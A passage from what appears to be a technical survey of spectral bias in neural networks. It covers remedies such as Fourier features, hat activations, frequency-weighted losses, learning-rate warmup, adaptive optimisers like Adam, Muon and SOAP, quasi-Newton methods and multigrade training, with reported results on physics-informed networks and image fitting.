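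A control experiment supports the explanation. Six subnetworks that all received the unscaled input did much worse on these equations than six that received differently scaled inputs, so the gain did not come just from splitting the network. Splitting does make the network smaller, because six subnetworks with 150 units per layer have about a sixth as many connections between hidden layers as one network with 900.

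### Grids and the hat activation

Another option is a learned grid encoding, which stores several trainable numbers at each point of a grid and interpolates between them. A small network then converts the interpolated numbers into the output. Each stored number affects the output only in the surrounding cells, so the kernel has a narrow peak and therefore large eigenvalues at high frequencies.

The one-dimensional case has a simple exact form. Linear interpolation on a grid with spacing 1/n is a sum of hat functions:

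f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ Hat(nx − i)

Hat(p) is zero up to p = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at p = 1, and falls back to zero at p = 2. Only neighbouring hats overlap. Apart from effects at the ends of the interval, the eigenvalue for a pattern whose phase advances by θ from one grid point to the next is

(2 + cos θ)/3n

The eigenvalues of the smoothest pattern (θ = 0) and the fastest-varying one (θ = π) differ only by a factor of three, so at the best constant learning rate, every pattern's error at least halves at each step. For evenly spaced ReLU units, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴.

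Hong and colleagues proposed using the hat as an activation function in ordinary networks. Their proof that the ratio stays bounded requires one-dimensional inputs and fixed inner weights, so it applies to the grid but not to deep networks, where the evidence for the hat is experimental.

One experiment used six-layer networks to fit a sum of ten sine waves. The ReLU network still had a training loss of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes through the data. The hat network reached 10⁻²² after 800 passes, and its error fell rapidly at every frequency. However, the hat network started from larger weights, which can weaken spectral bias by themselves. A test on a greyscale photograph is a fairer comparison because both networks had the same distribution of initial weights and the same initial learning rate. The hat network reproduced the fine detail, while the ReLU network blurred it.

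Hong and colleagues also compared their method with a phase-shift network, in which 16 subnetworks learn separate frequency bands, each shifted down to low frequencies. The target contained frequencies up to 203. After 1,000 passes, the phase-shift network had an error of around 10⁻¹, compared with around 10⁻¹³ for a single-layer hat network with a similar number of weights. The hat network was 25,000 units wide and was trained on only 1,000 points, so this result is mainly evidence about how quickly the networks fit the data.

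Grids are also an important baseline for coordinate networks. For signals with detail throughout the space, at least, *Grids Often Outperform Implicit Neural Representations at Compressing Dense Signals* (2025) challenges the early claim that these networks could store a signal more compactly than a grid. A plain grid still cannot represent waves shorter than two cells, and its size grows quickly with dimension. A grid with 1,000 points per side has a million points in two dimensions and a billion in three.

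### Losses that weight error by frequency

Weighting the loss can also compensate for small eigenvalues. Suppose the kernel's modes are waves with eigenvalues λₖ, and the loss multiplies the squared error at frequency k by wₖ. Gradient descent then reduces the error at that frequency at the rate wₖλₖ. If λₖ = 1/(1 + k²), a weight of 1 + k² makes all the rates equal. This is one case of the Sobolev loss, which uses a power of 1 + k² as the weight.

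A fixed formula takes no account of how much energy the target has at each frequency. The binned spectral power loss of Chakraborty and colleagues therefore compares the output's energy with the target's in each frequency band. For their one-dimensional test, the full loss is the squared error plus a penalty of the form

μ [1 − (|f̂(k)| + ε)/(|ĝ(k)| + ε)]²

where f̂(k) and ĝ(k) are the Fourier coefficients of the output and the target, μ sets the strength of the penalty, and ε prevents division by very small numbers. If the output's amplitude is wrong by a small amount δ, the penalty is μδ²/(|ĝ(k)| + ε)². With ε = 0, a wave with a hundredth of another's amplitude thus receives 10,000 times the weight. The penalty ignores the phase of each wave, so the squared error still has to put the waves in the right place.

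The table shows the final mean squared error for the sum of ten sine waves, which was 0.202 without a penalty. The comparison method directly penalises the difference between the Fourier coefficients.

| Strength μ | Spectral power penalty | Direct Fourier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.206 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.226 |
| 7.5 | 0.048 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.381 |

In Chakraborty and colleagues' results, the spectral power penalty reduced the error about elevenfold at its best setting, but only 2.5-fold at a strength of 10 and not at all at 0.1. This contradicts their description of it as better by an order of magnitude at every strength they tried. The direct penalty beat plain squared error at only one setting.

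In forecasts of the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the choice of ε involved a trade-off between forecast error and error in the energy spectrum. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the forecast error fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but the relative error in the spectrum was still about 1,081. With ε = 0, the spectrum error fell to 0.36, but the forecast error was 0.16. Both settings improved on the plain loss on average, although the forecast errors varied widely between runs. In two-dimensional turbulence, the penalty kept long forecasts stable and preserved their small structures, but did not noticeably improve how closely they followed the true flow.

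The derivatives in a PINN's loss also weight errors by frequency. For Poisson's equation, the loss multiplies the squared error at frequency k by k⁴, which would more than cancel a 1/k² decay in the eigenvalues. But PINNs generally use smooth activations, whose high-frequency content can fall exponentially. This helps explain why PINNs usually still learn low frequencies first.

### Physics-informed networks and neural operators

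No single experiment ranks all these methods, and the best choice depends on the task. Fourier features have become part of the standard design for PINNs. In *PINNeval*, von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) argue that a comparison is informative only if the rest of the training method is competitive. Their reference model is a five-layer network with random Fourier features. Adding a quasi-Newton stage to this network's training cut its error by a factor of up to 17,000. In that case, much of the earlier error came from the optimiser rather than from a lack of high frequencies in the network.

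For neural operators, the training inputs can determine the eigenvalues. Ainslie and colleagues show that when a single matrix learns to solve Poisson's equation, its error at wavenumber k falls with training time t as e^(−σₖ²t), where σₖ² is the variance of the training inputs at that wavenumber. Their smooth inputs have a variance of 1/k⁴, so the matrix learns wavenumber 10 10,000 times more slowly than wavenumber 1. If the inputs have equal variance at all wavenumbers, it learns them all at the same rate.

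This remedy is less effective for nonlinear operators, whose training loss levelled off even with such inputs. Methods that assume one learning rate for each frequency may work well for a coordinate network but do little for a dense operator, because the slow modes of dense networks mix many wavenumbers.

### Fitting noise

Hong and colleagues tested how removing spectral bias affects the way networks fit noise. They trained two-layer networks on a smooth wave plus a smaller wave that served as noise, and measured the error against the smooth wave alone. With high-frequency noise, the ReLU network's error fell and then rose, as in the MNIST experiment of Rahaman and colleagues. With the hat activation, the error curve looked much the same at every noise frequency.

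Early stopping is therefore less effective at keeping a network without spectral bias from fitting high-frequency noise. Together with the overfitting that Tancik and colleagues measured at large σ, this is good evidence that learning high frequencies faster hurts generalization when data are noisy or sparse. This matters much less if the aim is to store a clean image at the pixels used for training.

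### Tuning to an unknown frequency range

The right value of σ depends on the target's frequencies, which may not be known in advance. Tancik and colleagues tried to avoid searching for σ by training the feature frequencies together with the network's weights. The feature frequencies hardly changed, and the results did not improve.

A mismatch between the target's spectrum and the frequencies inside the network can impair learning of even the low frequencies. *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) trained a four-layer SIREN with the standard initialisation on an audio recording dominated by high frequencies. The network failed to learn the high frequencies, and also failed to learn low frequencies that it could represent. The paper calls this a spectral bottleneck and attributes it to the mismatch. If the kernel were fixed and its modes were waves, each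 mode would evolve independently, so high-frequency error could not block low-frequency learning in this way.

The choice of scales seems to matter less in multi-scale networks. Liu and colleagues report that their results did not depend strongly on it, although a wider range of scales gave faster convergence. Xu and colleagues nevertheless say that the number and size of the scales should depend on the solution, and they cite a PINN that adjusts its scales during training. *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) uses the spectral structure of a differential equation's operator to choose the initial frequencies.

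### Effects on sharpness

Neither Tancik and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues measured sharpness, so it remains unclear whether their methods require smaller learning rates. The kernel's predictions differ between methods.

For Fourier features with a fixed number of frequencies, a larger σ should not raise the initial sharpness under squared loss. Each cosine and sine pair contributes cos² + sin² = 1 to the squared length of the mapped input, whatever its frequency. In a wide network, the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and therefore the sum of its eigenvalues, is the same for every σ. If the eigenvalues at high frequencies grow, others must shrink. If only the output weights are trained, the largest eigenvalue falls roughly in proportion to 1/σ, which allows a larger learning rate. With a ReLU network on top of the map, it would fall less, because the network's kernel stays positive even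 for unrelated inputs, which leaves a large eigenvalue for the constant pattern.

Adding the map can still raise the sharpness. With 256 frequencies, the mapped input has a squared length of 256, compared with at most 2 for a pixel position whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The first layer's contribution to the kernel grows with this squared length. Dividing the features by 16 reduces the squared length to 1 without changing their frequencies.

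In a SIREN, the frequency factor ω₀ directly affects the curvature of the loss. The survey *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) describes a common version that writes each hidden weight matrix as W = ω₀W̃, trains W̃, and divides its initial values by ω₀. The initial function is the same, but with ω₀ = 30, the gradients with respect to W̃ are 30 times as large as those with respect to W, and the curvature is 900 times as large. If gradient descent trained only those layers, the largest stable learning rate would be 900 times smaller, but each step at that rate would change W by the same amount as when training W directly. The main effect in a full network is therefore on how fast different layers train relative to each other.

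Weighted losses can raise the sharpness most directly. If the weighted eigenvalue wₖλₖ at some high frequency exceeds the original maximum, that frequency sets the new stability limit. Weights that raise the small eigenvalues no higher than the original maximum would speed up the slow modes without lowering the limit.

Hong and colleagues' learning rates do not settle the question. Their hat networks' initial learning rate was 100 times smaller than the ReLU network's in one experiment, 15 times larger in another, and the same in the photograph test. They trained with Adam and did not search for the largest stable rate. Sharpening later in training could also differ. In the linear model of Yoo and colleagues, fitting a target along weak patterns requires large weights and produces a sharp minimum. Inputs that strengthen those patterns should therefore reduce progressive sharpening, even if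 they make the loss sharper at the start.

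## Remedies that change the step

Changing the inputs, activation or loss alters the eigenvalues that make fine detail slow to learn. Other remedies keep all three fixed and change the weight updates, either by varying the learning rate over time or by taking larger steps in flat directions than in steep ones.

### Warmup and clipping

In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer and colleagues (2021) use curvature to explain why training benefits from warmup, the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start. They argue that warmup and other stabilising techniques help the weights avoid sharply curved regions early in training, or move from them to flatter regions that tolerate a higher learning rate.

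For example, in the catapult model, training at a learning rate of 1.25 lowers the curvature from 2 to about 1.02, which raises the highest rate that avoids divergence from 2 to about 3.9. A rate of 2.5 would have made the run diverge at the start, but now it causes only another catapult.

A warmup that stayed below a rate of 1 would hardly change the curvature in this model. The curvature falls only when the rate crosses the stability threshold, and a gradual rise crosses it by a small margin. Suppose the sharpness is 200, which puts the threshold at 0.01. Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.0101 makes the oscillation grow by 2 per cent per step, which leaves time for self-stabilisation to lower the sharpness. A jump to 0.1 would multiply the oscillation by 19 at every step.

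Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that warmup helps mainly by letting the network tolerate a larger final learning rate. The dynamics during warmup depend on whether the sharpness is naturally rising or falling at the start. They also used the catapult to choose a higher starting rate, which shortened the warmup and sometimes made it unnecessary.

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, so no step of gradient descent can be longer than ηC. For example, along a single steep direction with curvature 250, with η = 0.01 and C = 1, the error would grow by half at each step without clipping, but clipping lets it grow only until the weight bounces between points about 0.01 apart.

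Clipping prevents divergence, but it does not necessarily lower the sharpness. Self-stabilisation offsets progressive sharpening only if the oscillation is wide enough. If the clipping limit keeps the oscillation too narrow, the sharpness can continue to rise.

### Step sizes tuned to the curvature

A more direct approach is to measure the sharpness S and set the learning rate to c/S, where c is below 2. Each step is then stable on the local quadratic approximation of the loss. But setting the rate to 1/S at each step did worse than a fixed rate in the 2021 experiments by Cohen and colleagues.

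The equations for self-stabilisation suggest why. At a rate of c/S, each step multiplies the displacement along the sharpest direction by 1 − c. With c = 1, the displacement disappears in one step, so there is no oscillation to hold the sharpness down. If ordinary descent raises the sharpness by ηα per step, with α constant, then

S² = S₀² + 2cαt

after t steps, where S₀ is the initial sharpness. The learning rate shrinks roughly as 1/√t.

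For example, let S₀ = 20, α = 8 and c = 1. After 10,000 steps, the sharpness reaches 400 and the learning rate has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0025. The learning rates add up to 48 over these steps. At a fixed rate of 0.05, the sharpness would level off at the threshold of 40 after 50 steps, and the rates would add up to 500 over the same 10,000 steps. The loss usually falls more slowly per unit of training time at the edge of stability, which offsets part of the fixed rate's tenfold advantage.

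Roulet and colleagues (2024) studied this feedback in *Stepping on the Edge*. Classical learning-rate tuners often reduced the loss more in a single step than a constant rate did, but they did worse over a long run of full-batch training. The researchers' own tuner, which prioritizes keeping the sharpness stable, beat well-chosen constant rates in full-batch training and produced schedules that resembled warmup. With small batches, sampling noise changed the results, and some classical tuners worked well at suitable batch sizes.

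### How RMSProp sets its own step

RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, also adapts its step to the curvature, but the oscillation does the adapting. The simplest version uses one running average ν of the squared gradient length for the whole network:

ν ← β₂ν + (1 − β₂)‖∇L(w)‖²

w ← w − (η/√ν) ∇L(w)

The effective learning rate is η/√ν. Training reaches the edge of stability when the sharpness equals 2 divided by this rate, which means that

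η/√ν = 2/S

At the edge, RMSProp therefore takes the largest stable step for the current curvature, whatever the value of η.

*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) explains how the optimiser stays at the edge of stability. As with Adam, a growing oscillation produces larger gradients, which here raise ν and shrink the effective step, so the oscillation does not have to grow as wide as in plain gradient descent. Squaring removes the sign of the gradient, so ν changes smoothly even while the weights bounce back and forth.

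The setting η still matters because it controls the width of the oscillation. Suppose an oscillation of typical size σ along one sharp direction supplies nearly all of the gradient. Then √ν is about Sσ, and substituting this into the edge condition gives σ = η/2. The central flow then becomes approximately

dw/dt = −(2/S)[∇L(w) + (η²/8)∇S(w)]

The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and doubling η makes it four times as strong relative to the loss gradient. The effective step, 2/S, is larger where S is lower. Cohen and colleagues call this "acceleration via regularization" and use it to explain the experiments by Roulet and colleagues. A tuner that keeps every step below the threshold suppresses the oscillation and so loses the push towards flatter regions.

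### Adam at the edge

Adam can hold training at the edge of stability even on a quadratic, where the curvature never changes, because it divides each step by the root of a running average of squared gradients. Fong and Yang (2026) prove this for several simple losses in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*. While the steps are stable, the gradients shrink and the average falls, which makes the steps larger. Once the steps are too large, the weights overshoot and the gradients grow, which makes the steps smaller again.

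With one weight, no momentum and learning rate η, Adam's equilibrium is an endless bounce between η/2 and −η/2 around the minimum, if the small constant that Adam adds to its divisors is negligible. The curvature does not affect the width of the bounce. With the usual momentum setting of β₁ = 0.9, the bounce is 19 times narrower, and it shrinks further only if η is reduced.

For losses with many weights, Fong and Yang propose a measure called active curvature. Let g be the gradient, H the Hessian and D the diagonal matrix of Adam's divisors. The active curvature is

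W = [(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)] η (gᵀD⁻¹HD⁻¹g)/(gᵀD⁻¹g)

and the stability threshold is W = 2. Preconditioned sharpness records the steepest rescaled direction, even if the gradient there is zero. Active curvature gives more weight to directions in which the gradient is large. On the simplest quadratic they study, with Adam's default settings, W cannot stay below about 1.991 indefinitely.

In full-batch training of a residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, preconditioned sharpness sometimes stayed well above its threshold, especially without momentum. Active curvature stayed close to 2 for most of training. Above the threshold, momentum complicates the theory because the error can keep shrinking for a while if the accumulated momentum points the right way.

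Fong and Yang also predicted that successive gradients would point in nearly opposite directions. They observed this in several kinds of network, including the language model GPT-2 medium. Averaging the weights over successive steps removed much of the oscillation and often gave a lower loss.

These reversals are not fully independent evidence for the theory. On a quadratic, with no momentum and D fixed, a gradient that exactly reverses gives W = 2 whatever caused the reversal. The proof that Adam returns to the threshold from either side is stronger support, although it covers much simpler losses than those of real networks.

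### Equalising the curvature

Preconditioning uses different step sizes in directions of different curvature. The table shows its effect on the earlier example, with curvatures 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. The step in each direction is divided by a power of that direction's curvature, and the learning rate is the best constant value.

| Divisor | Rescaled curvatures | Condition number | Steps to cut the slowest error tenfold |
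|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 10, 1, 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,152 |
| Square root of curvature | 10, 3.2, 1, 0.32 | 32 | 37 |
| Curvature | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Well-tuned Polyak momentum approaches the speed in the second row without changing the curvatures, because its convergence depends on the square root of the condition number. Farhani, Kazachek and Wang (2022), in *Momentum Diminishes the Effect of Spectral Bias in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, used the neural tangent kernel to analyse momentum in PINNs. They concluded that momentum significantly reduces spectral bias, and their wide networks could learn solutions with high-frequency features.

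A separate divisor for each weight works well only if the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. Take a bowl with curvatures 100 and 1 and rotate it by 45 degrees. Its Hessian becomes

[50.5 49.5]

[49.5 50.5]

Both weights now have the same curvature, 50.5, so dividing by it leaves the condition number at 100. To equalise the curvatures along the rotated directions, the optimiser must first find those directions.

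### One step of SOAP and one of Muon

A full preconditioner for a layer of 256 × 256 weights would have 65,536 rows and columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. SOAP instead keeps two 256 × 256 matrices, L and R, for the layer's rows and columns. Harari, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Adam*, describe its steps. If G is the gradient of the layer's weight matrix, one SOAP step does the following:

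1. It adds GGᵀ to the running record L, and GᵀG to R.
2. It takes the eigenvectors of L and R as new axes and rotates the gradient into them.
3. It takes an AdamW step along the new axes.
4. It rotates the step back and applies it to the weights.

L and R are computed from correlations between gradients, not from the Hessian. How much SOAP helps therefore depends on how closely the main directions of the gradient match those of the curvature.

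Muon keeps no record of past gradients beyond its momentum. It factors the averaged gradient as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. It then sets all the singular values to 1 and takes the step −ηUVᵀ. *Muon with Spectral Guidance* (Lu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) points out that this is equivalent to giving each direction its own learning rate, η/σ, where σ is that direction's singular value.

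Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by applying a short matrix formula repeatedly. One version replaces each strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.1 rises to 0.47 after four applications and to 0.998 after eight, while a strength of 1 does not change.

Suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix has curvatures of 100 and 0.1 along its two diagonal entries, and both entries have an error of 1, so the gradient has strengths of 100 and 0.1. Without momentum, Muon at η = 0.05 reduces both errors by 0.05 per step and removes them in 20 steps. Gradient descent at its best constant learning rate takes 1,152 steps to cut the slower error tenfold. But Muon's steps do not shrink as the errors do, so from most other starting points it would end up bouncing around the minimum until η decreased.

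Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mousse* that Muon's equal treatment of steep and flat directions can cause instability in the steep ones and slow progress in the flat ones. Their optimiser, Mousse, first rescales the gradient using records like SOAP's L and R, then applies Muon's step. On language models of 160 million to 800 million parameters, it needed about 12 per cent fewer steps than Muon to reach the same loss, with about 3 per cent more computing time.

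### Results on scientific problems

SOAP has performed well on PINNs, while Muon has been less consistent. *Lightweight Geometric Adaptation for Training Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares optimisers on four differential equations. The table gives the relative error averaged over five runs. Where a solution has several components, the error is for the first. The last column is for SOAP with the paper's correction added.

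| Equation | AdamW | Muon | SOAP | Corrected SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ten dimensions | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gray–Scott | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Belousov–Zhabotinsky | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, two dimensions | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |

SOAP's error was between 3.5 and about 320 times smaller than AdamW's. Muon's error was smaller than SOAP's on two of the equations, but on the last one it was about 30 per cent larger than AdamW's in the component shown and about 20 per cent smaller in the other.

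The correction adds a multiple of the recent change in the gradient to the current gradient, to anticipate the next one. Its strength is proportional to 1 − tanh κ, where κ is the curvature along the last step, so at κ = 3 it has only 0.5 per cent of its strength at κ = 0. Weakening the correction protects training in directions of high curvature. When the weight overshoots there and the gradient reverses, the change in the gradient points the same way as the new gradient, so adding it would make the next overshoot larger.

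Lu and colleagues found only a small advantage for Muon on Burgers' equation, a standard test problem with a steep front. Its mean squared error was 12 per cent lower than Adam's, and training took 24 per cent longer. Their own variant, SpecMuon, adjusts the step in the leading directions according to the current loss. Its error was 64 per cent lower than Adam's, and training took 50 per cent longer. But when searching for good settings, they tried a momentum of 0.9 for SpecMuon and nothing above 0.02 for Muon, so the comparison probably understates what Muon can do.

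Harari and colleagues tested the same family of optimisers on networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. SOAP reached AdamW's lowest force error 4.9 times faster on a solid electrolyte and 5.8 times faster on liquid water. These figures compare computing time, so they include the extra time each SOAP step takes. On water, Muon's energy error was about twice AdamW's.

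A hybrid of SOAP and Muon did especially well when force data were scarce. On the electrolyte, with half the force data, it was about as accurate as AdamW with all of them. With 5 per cent of the force data, its model still gave stable simulations, while those run with AdamW's model broke down almost immediately. On water, the hybrid needed extra tuning, which makes plain SOAP the safer choice.

Even SOAP can leave a large avoidable error. Von Bargen and colleagues compared a specialised PINN architecture trained with SOAP alone against a smaller, standard network trained with SOAP and then with SSBroyden2, a quasi-Newton method that estimates the inverse of the Hessian from successive gradients. On the wave equation, the second approach had a median error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the first, and took 5 minutes to train instead of 111. On the Rayleigh–Taylor instability,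 in which a heavy fluid sinks into a lighter one, its error was only 2 per cent lower, though training was seven times faster.

The two approaches also differed in numerical precision, but in separate tests, higher precision alone made no measurable difference, and switching to the smaller network under SOAP mostly increased the error. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from the quasi-Newton stage. SSBroyden2 stores a value for every pair of weights, which takes about 3 gigabytes for 20,000 weights and 8 terabytes for a million. It is therefore practical only for small networks.

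### Multirate gradient descent

He et al. propose multirate gradient descent to speed up the slow modes without a preconditioner. The method applies to losses whose Hessian eigenvalues fall into widely separated groups. An occasional large step reduces the error in the flattest group but greatly increases it in the steeper groups. The method then takes enough small steps to undo that increase. The learning rate for each group is at most 1 divided by the group's largest eigenvalue.

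Suppose a quadratic loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another. One step at a learning rate of 8 cuts the error in the low-curvature direction to 20 per cent of its size but multiplies the error in the high-curvature direction by 799. Five steps at 0.008 then reduce the high-curvature error to 26 per cent of its original size and hardly change the low-curvature error. Two such cycles, or 12 steps, reduce both errors more than tenfold. At the best constant rate, a tenfold reduction takes 1,152 steps.

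On an exact quadratic, the order of the steps affects the errors along the way but not the final result. In this example, the steep error never exceeds its starting value if the small steps come first, but it grows almost 800-fold before shrinking if the large step comes first. In a network, growth that large could carry the weights far outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds. He and colleagues suggest that their theory partly explains warmup, which also takes small steps before large ones.

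Their proofs cover quadratics and strongly convex losses in which the groups hardly interact. They recommend the method for the later stages of training, when a network's loss is more likely to resemble such a function. The speed-up also depends on large gaps between the groups. The kernel eigenvalues of simple ReLU networks fall smoothly with frequency k, as 1/k², so for spectral bias there may be no natural place to divide them into groups. The method is better suited to data that vary on very different scales in different directions.

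### Quasi-Newton methods and spectral bias

Xu and colleagues report in their review that spectral bias also appears with L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, although a method that uses the Hessian should remove the bias if equalising the curvature speeds up the slow modes. Quasi-Newton methods approximate an ideal second-order step. For a linear model with squared loss, that ideal is a full Gauss–Newton step, which removes all the error the model can correct, whatever its frequency.

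The Levenberg–Marquardt method adds a damping constant μ for safety. Each step multiplies the error in a mode with eigenvalue λ by μ/(λ + μ). With μ = 1, reducing the error tenfold in modes with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 takes 1, 1, 4 and 25 steps, respectively. The slowest mode still finishes last, but gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 needs about 2,300 steps for the same reduction in that mode. *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a PINN trained with Adam captured only the lower frequencies of a solution, while one trained with Levenberg–Marquardt did better.

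L-BFGS is a much rougher approximation. It stores a limited number of recent weight changes and the matching gradient changes. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes how L-BFGS often starts from a single scale for all directions and corrects it with these stored pairs. With 20 pairs, the correction can affect at most 40 directions, even in a network with 10,000 weights. The remaining directions share one step size, which can leave many modes learning slowly.

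A network can learn low frequencies before high ones even when its loss is better conditioned. *Challenges in Training PINNs* (2024) estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues after 41,000 iterations of Adam and L-BFGS, and found that L-BFGS's correction improved the conditioning of the loss. This is good evidence that L-BFGS helps, but a measurement late in training cannot show the order in which the network learned the frequencies.

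The results on the wave equation are harder to reconcile. In *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, both Adam and L-BFGS soon stopped making progress, whereas SSBroyden2 reached a very low error in the experiments by von Bargen and colleagues. The earlier paper attributes the failure to the approximate Hessian and a poor starting point. SSBroyden2 keeps a much fuller approximation of the Hessian, and it started from weights already trained with SOAP. But the networks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

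The SOAP, Muon and SSBroyden2 comparisons above measure total error, not error at each frequency. They show that preconditioning can make training much faster and more accurate, but not how much of the gain comes from high frequencies. The order in which frequencies are learned is also hard to interpret when training combines two optimisers. The lecture notes mention a common recommendation to start with Adam and switch to L-BFGS later, because L-BFGS is more likely to get stuck at saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall. Adam may then have fitted the low frequencies before L-BFGS starts.

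## Remedies that train the network in stages

Multigrade training splits a deep network into shallow blocks and trains them one after another. This changes which weights move, unlike preconditioning, which changes how far each weight moves in a step. Multigrade training is the remedy most explicitly aimed at both spectral bias and the edge of stability, and Zhang and colleagues cite both effects as part of their case for it.

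### The algorithm

Yuesheng Xu, a different researcher from the Xu behind the frequency principle, proposed the method in *Multi-Grade Deep Learning* (2023). The name comes from schools, where each grade builds on the last. For training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the procedure is:

1. Train a shallow network on the examples. Its hidden layers turn each input x into a list of features h₁(x), and its output layer g₁ turns the features into a prediction.
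2. Freeze this network and compute the error it leaves, yᵢ − g₁(h₁(xᵢ)).
3. Train a new shallow network whose inputs are the features h₁(xᵢ) and whose targets are the remaining errors.
4. Freeze the new network as well, and repeat with its features and the errors that still remain.

The finished model adds up the outputs of all the blocks, or grades:

f(x) = g₁(h₁(x)) + g₂(h₂(h₁(x))) + g₃(h₃(h₂(h₁(x)))) + …

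The program computes the frozen features only once, so each grade takes about as much computation as the one before. A new block can always output zero, so a fully trained grade never increases the squared training error. If its features contain nothing useful about the remaining error, the block may learn to output exactly zero, and progress then stops.

The number of grades need not be fixed in advance. Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Grade Deep Learning for Highly Oscillatory Fredholm Integral Equations*, add grades until the training error is small enough. Their equations, which describe wave scattering, have the form (I − K)y = f, where K is an integral operator and y is the unknown solution. If an approximate solution ŷ leaves a training error e = f − (I − K)ŷ, then

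(I − K)(y − ŷ) = e

The true error y − ŷ is therefore at most a constant times e if the equation has a unique solution. Jiang and Xu extend this to numerical integration and identify the training error as the main source of inaccuracy. They tested the method at wavenumbers up to 500, or about 160 cycles across the interval.

### How compositions produce high frequencies

The case against spectral bias rests on the fact that two slowly varying functions can combine into a rapidly varying one. Fang and Xu (2024), in *Addressing Spectral Bias of Deep Neural Networks by Multi-Grade Deep Learning*, illustrate this with the Jacobi–Anger identity:

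cos(a sin(bx)) = Σₙ Jₙ(a) cos(nbx)

The sum is over all integers n, and the coefficients Jₙ(a) are values of Bessel functions. Suppose a = 10 and b = 10π. The inner function, sin(10πx), has frequency 5. The outer function, cos(10u), completes about three cycles as u goes from −1 to 1. Their composition contains waves of frequency 40, 50 and 60, with amplitudes 0.64, 0.42 and 0.13. By a rule of thumb from radio engineering, over 98 per cent of the composition's energy lies below frequency (ab + b)/2π, which is 55 here.

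If an early block provides sin(10πx) as a feature, the next block only has to learn a three-cycle wave. The flower-shaped data of Rahaman and colleagues made high frequencies easier to learn in a similar way.

The identity also applies to a deep network trained all at once, since that network composes its layers too. It shows that suitable features would help, but not that training in grades is more likely to find them. The first block is trained only to fit the target well, not to produce features that later blocks can use.

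### Results on curves

Fang and Xu compared multigrade training with ordinary training on sums of 20 sine waves with frequencies from 10 to 200, sampled at 8,000 evenly spaced points. The table gives the squared error on new points, divided by the sum of the target's squared values.

| Amplitudes of the waves | Error, ordinary | Error, multigrade | Hours, ordinary | Hours, multigrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
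| Equal | 1.2 × 10⁻¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Falling with frequency | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Varying with position | 1.1 × 10⁻¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Rising with frequency | 7.7 × 10⁻¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 11.4 | 2.7 |

Multigrade training reduced the error by a factor of about 590 to 7,100. The first grade learned mostly low frequencies, the second middle ones, and later grades the highest. Ordinary training follows the same order but much more slowly. When the amplitudes rose with frequency, the network needed a fifth grade to fit the highest-frequency waves.

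Fitting these curves is a test of training methods rather than a practical use for a network. In the equal-amplitude case, joining the training points with straight lines would give a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, smaller than either network's.

On the circle and a four-petalled flower, with frequencies twice as high as those used by Rahaman and colleagues, staged training helped more where ordinary training did worse. In the hardest case, it reduced the relative error from 0.54 to 0.00021. In the easiest, where ordinary training had already reached 0.00023, it reduced the error about fivefold.

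Zhang and colleagues matched the two methods more closely, using the same depth, width, optimiser and number of passes through the data. Multigrade training reduced the test error 17-fold on an oscillating curve and 1.8-fold on a two-dimensional function, far less than in the table above. Each multigrade pass trains fewer weights, so equal passes gave ordinary training more computation. But multigrade training reset the learning rate to its full value at each new grade, whereas in ordinary training the rate only fell. The error dropped most sharply just after a new grade began, but the new block and the higher learning rate were introduced together, so their effects cannot be separated.

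### Results on images and digits

In their 2024 paper, Fang and Xu also trained coordinate networks on a quarter of the pixels of three colour pictures and tested them on the full pictures. Training in four grades beat ordinary training by 2.4, 3.9 and 2.9 dB. In a similar test on different photographs, Tancik and colleagues gained about 6 dB by using random Fourier features instead of plain coordinates.

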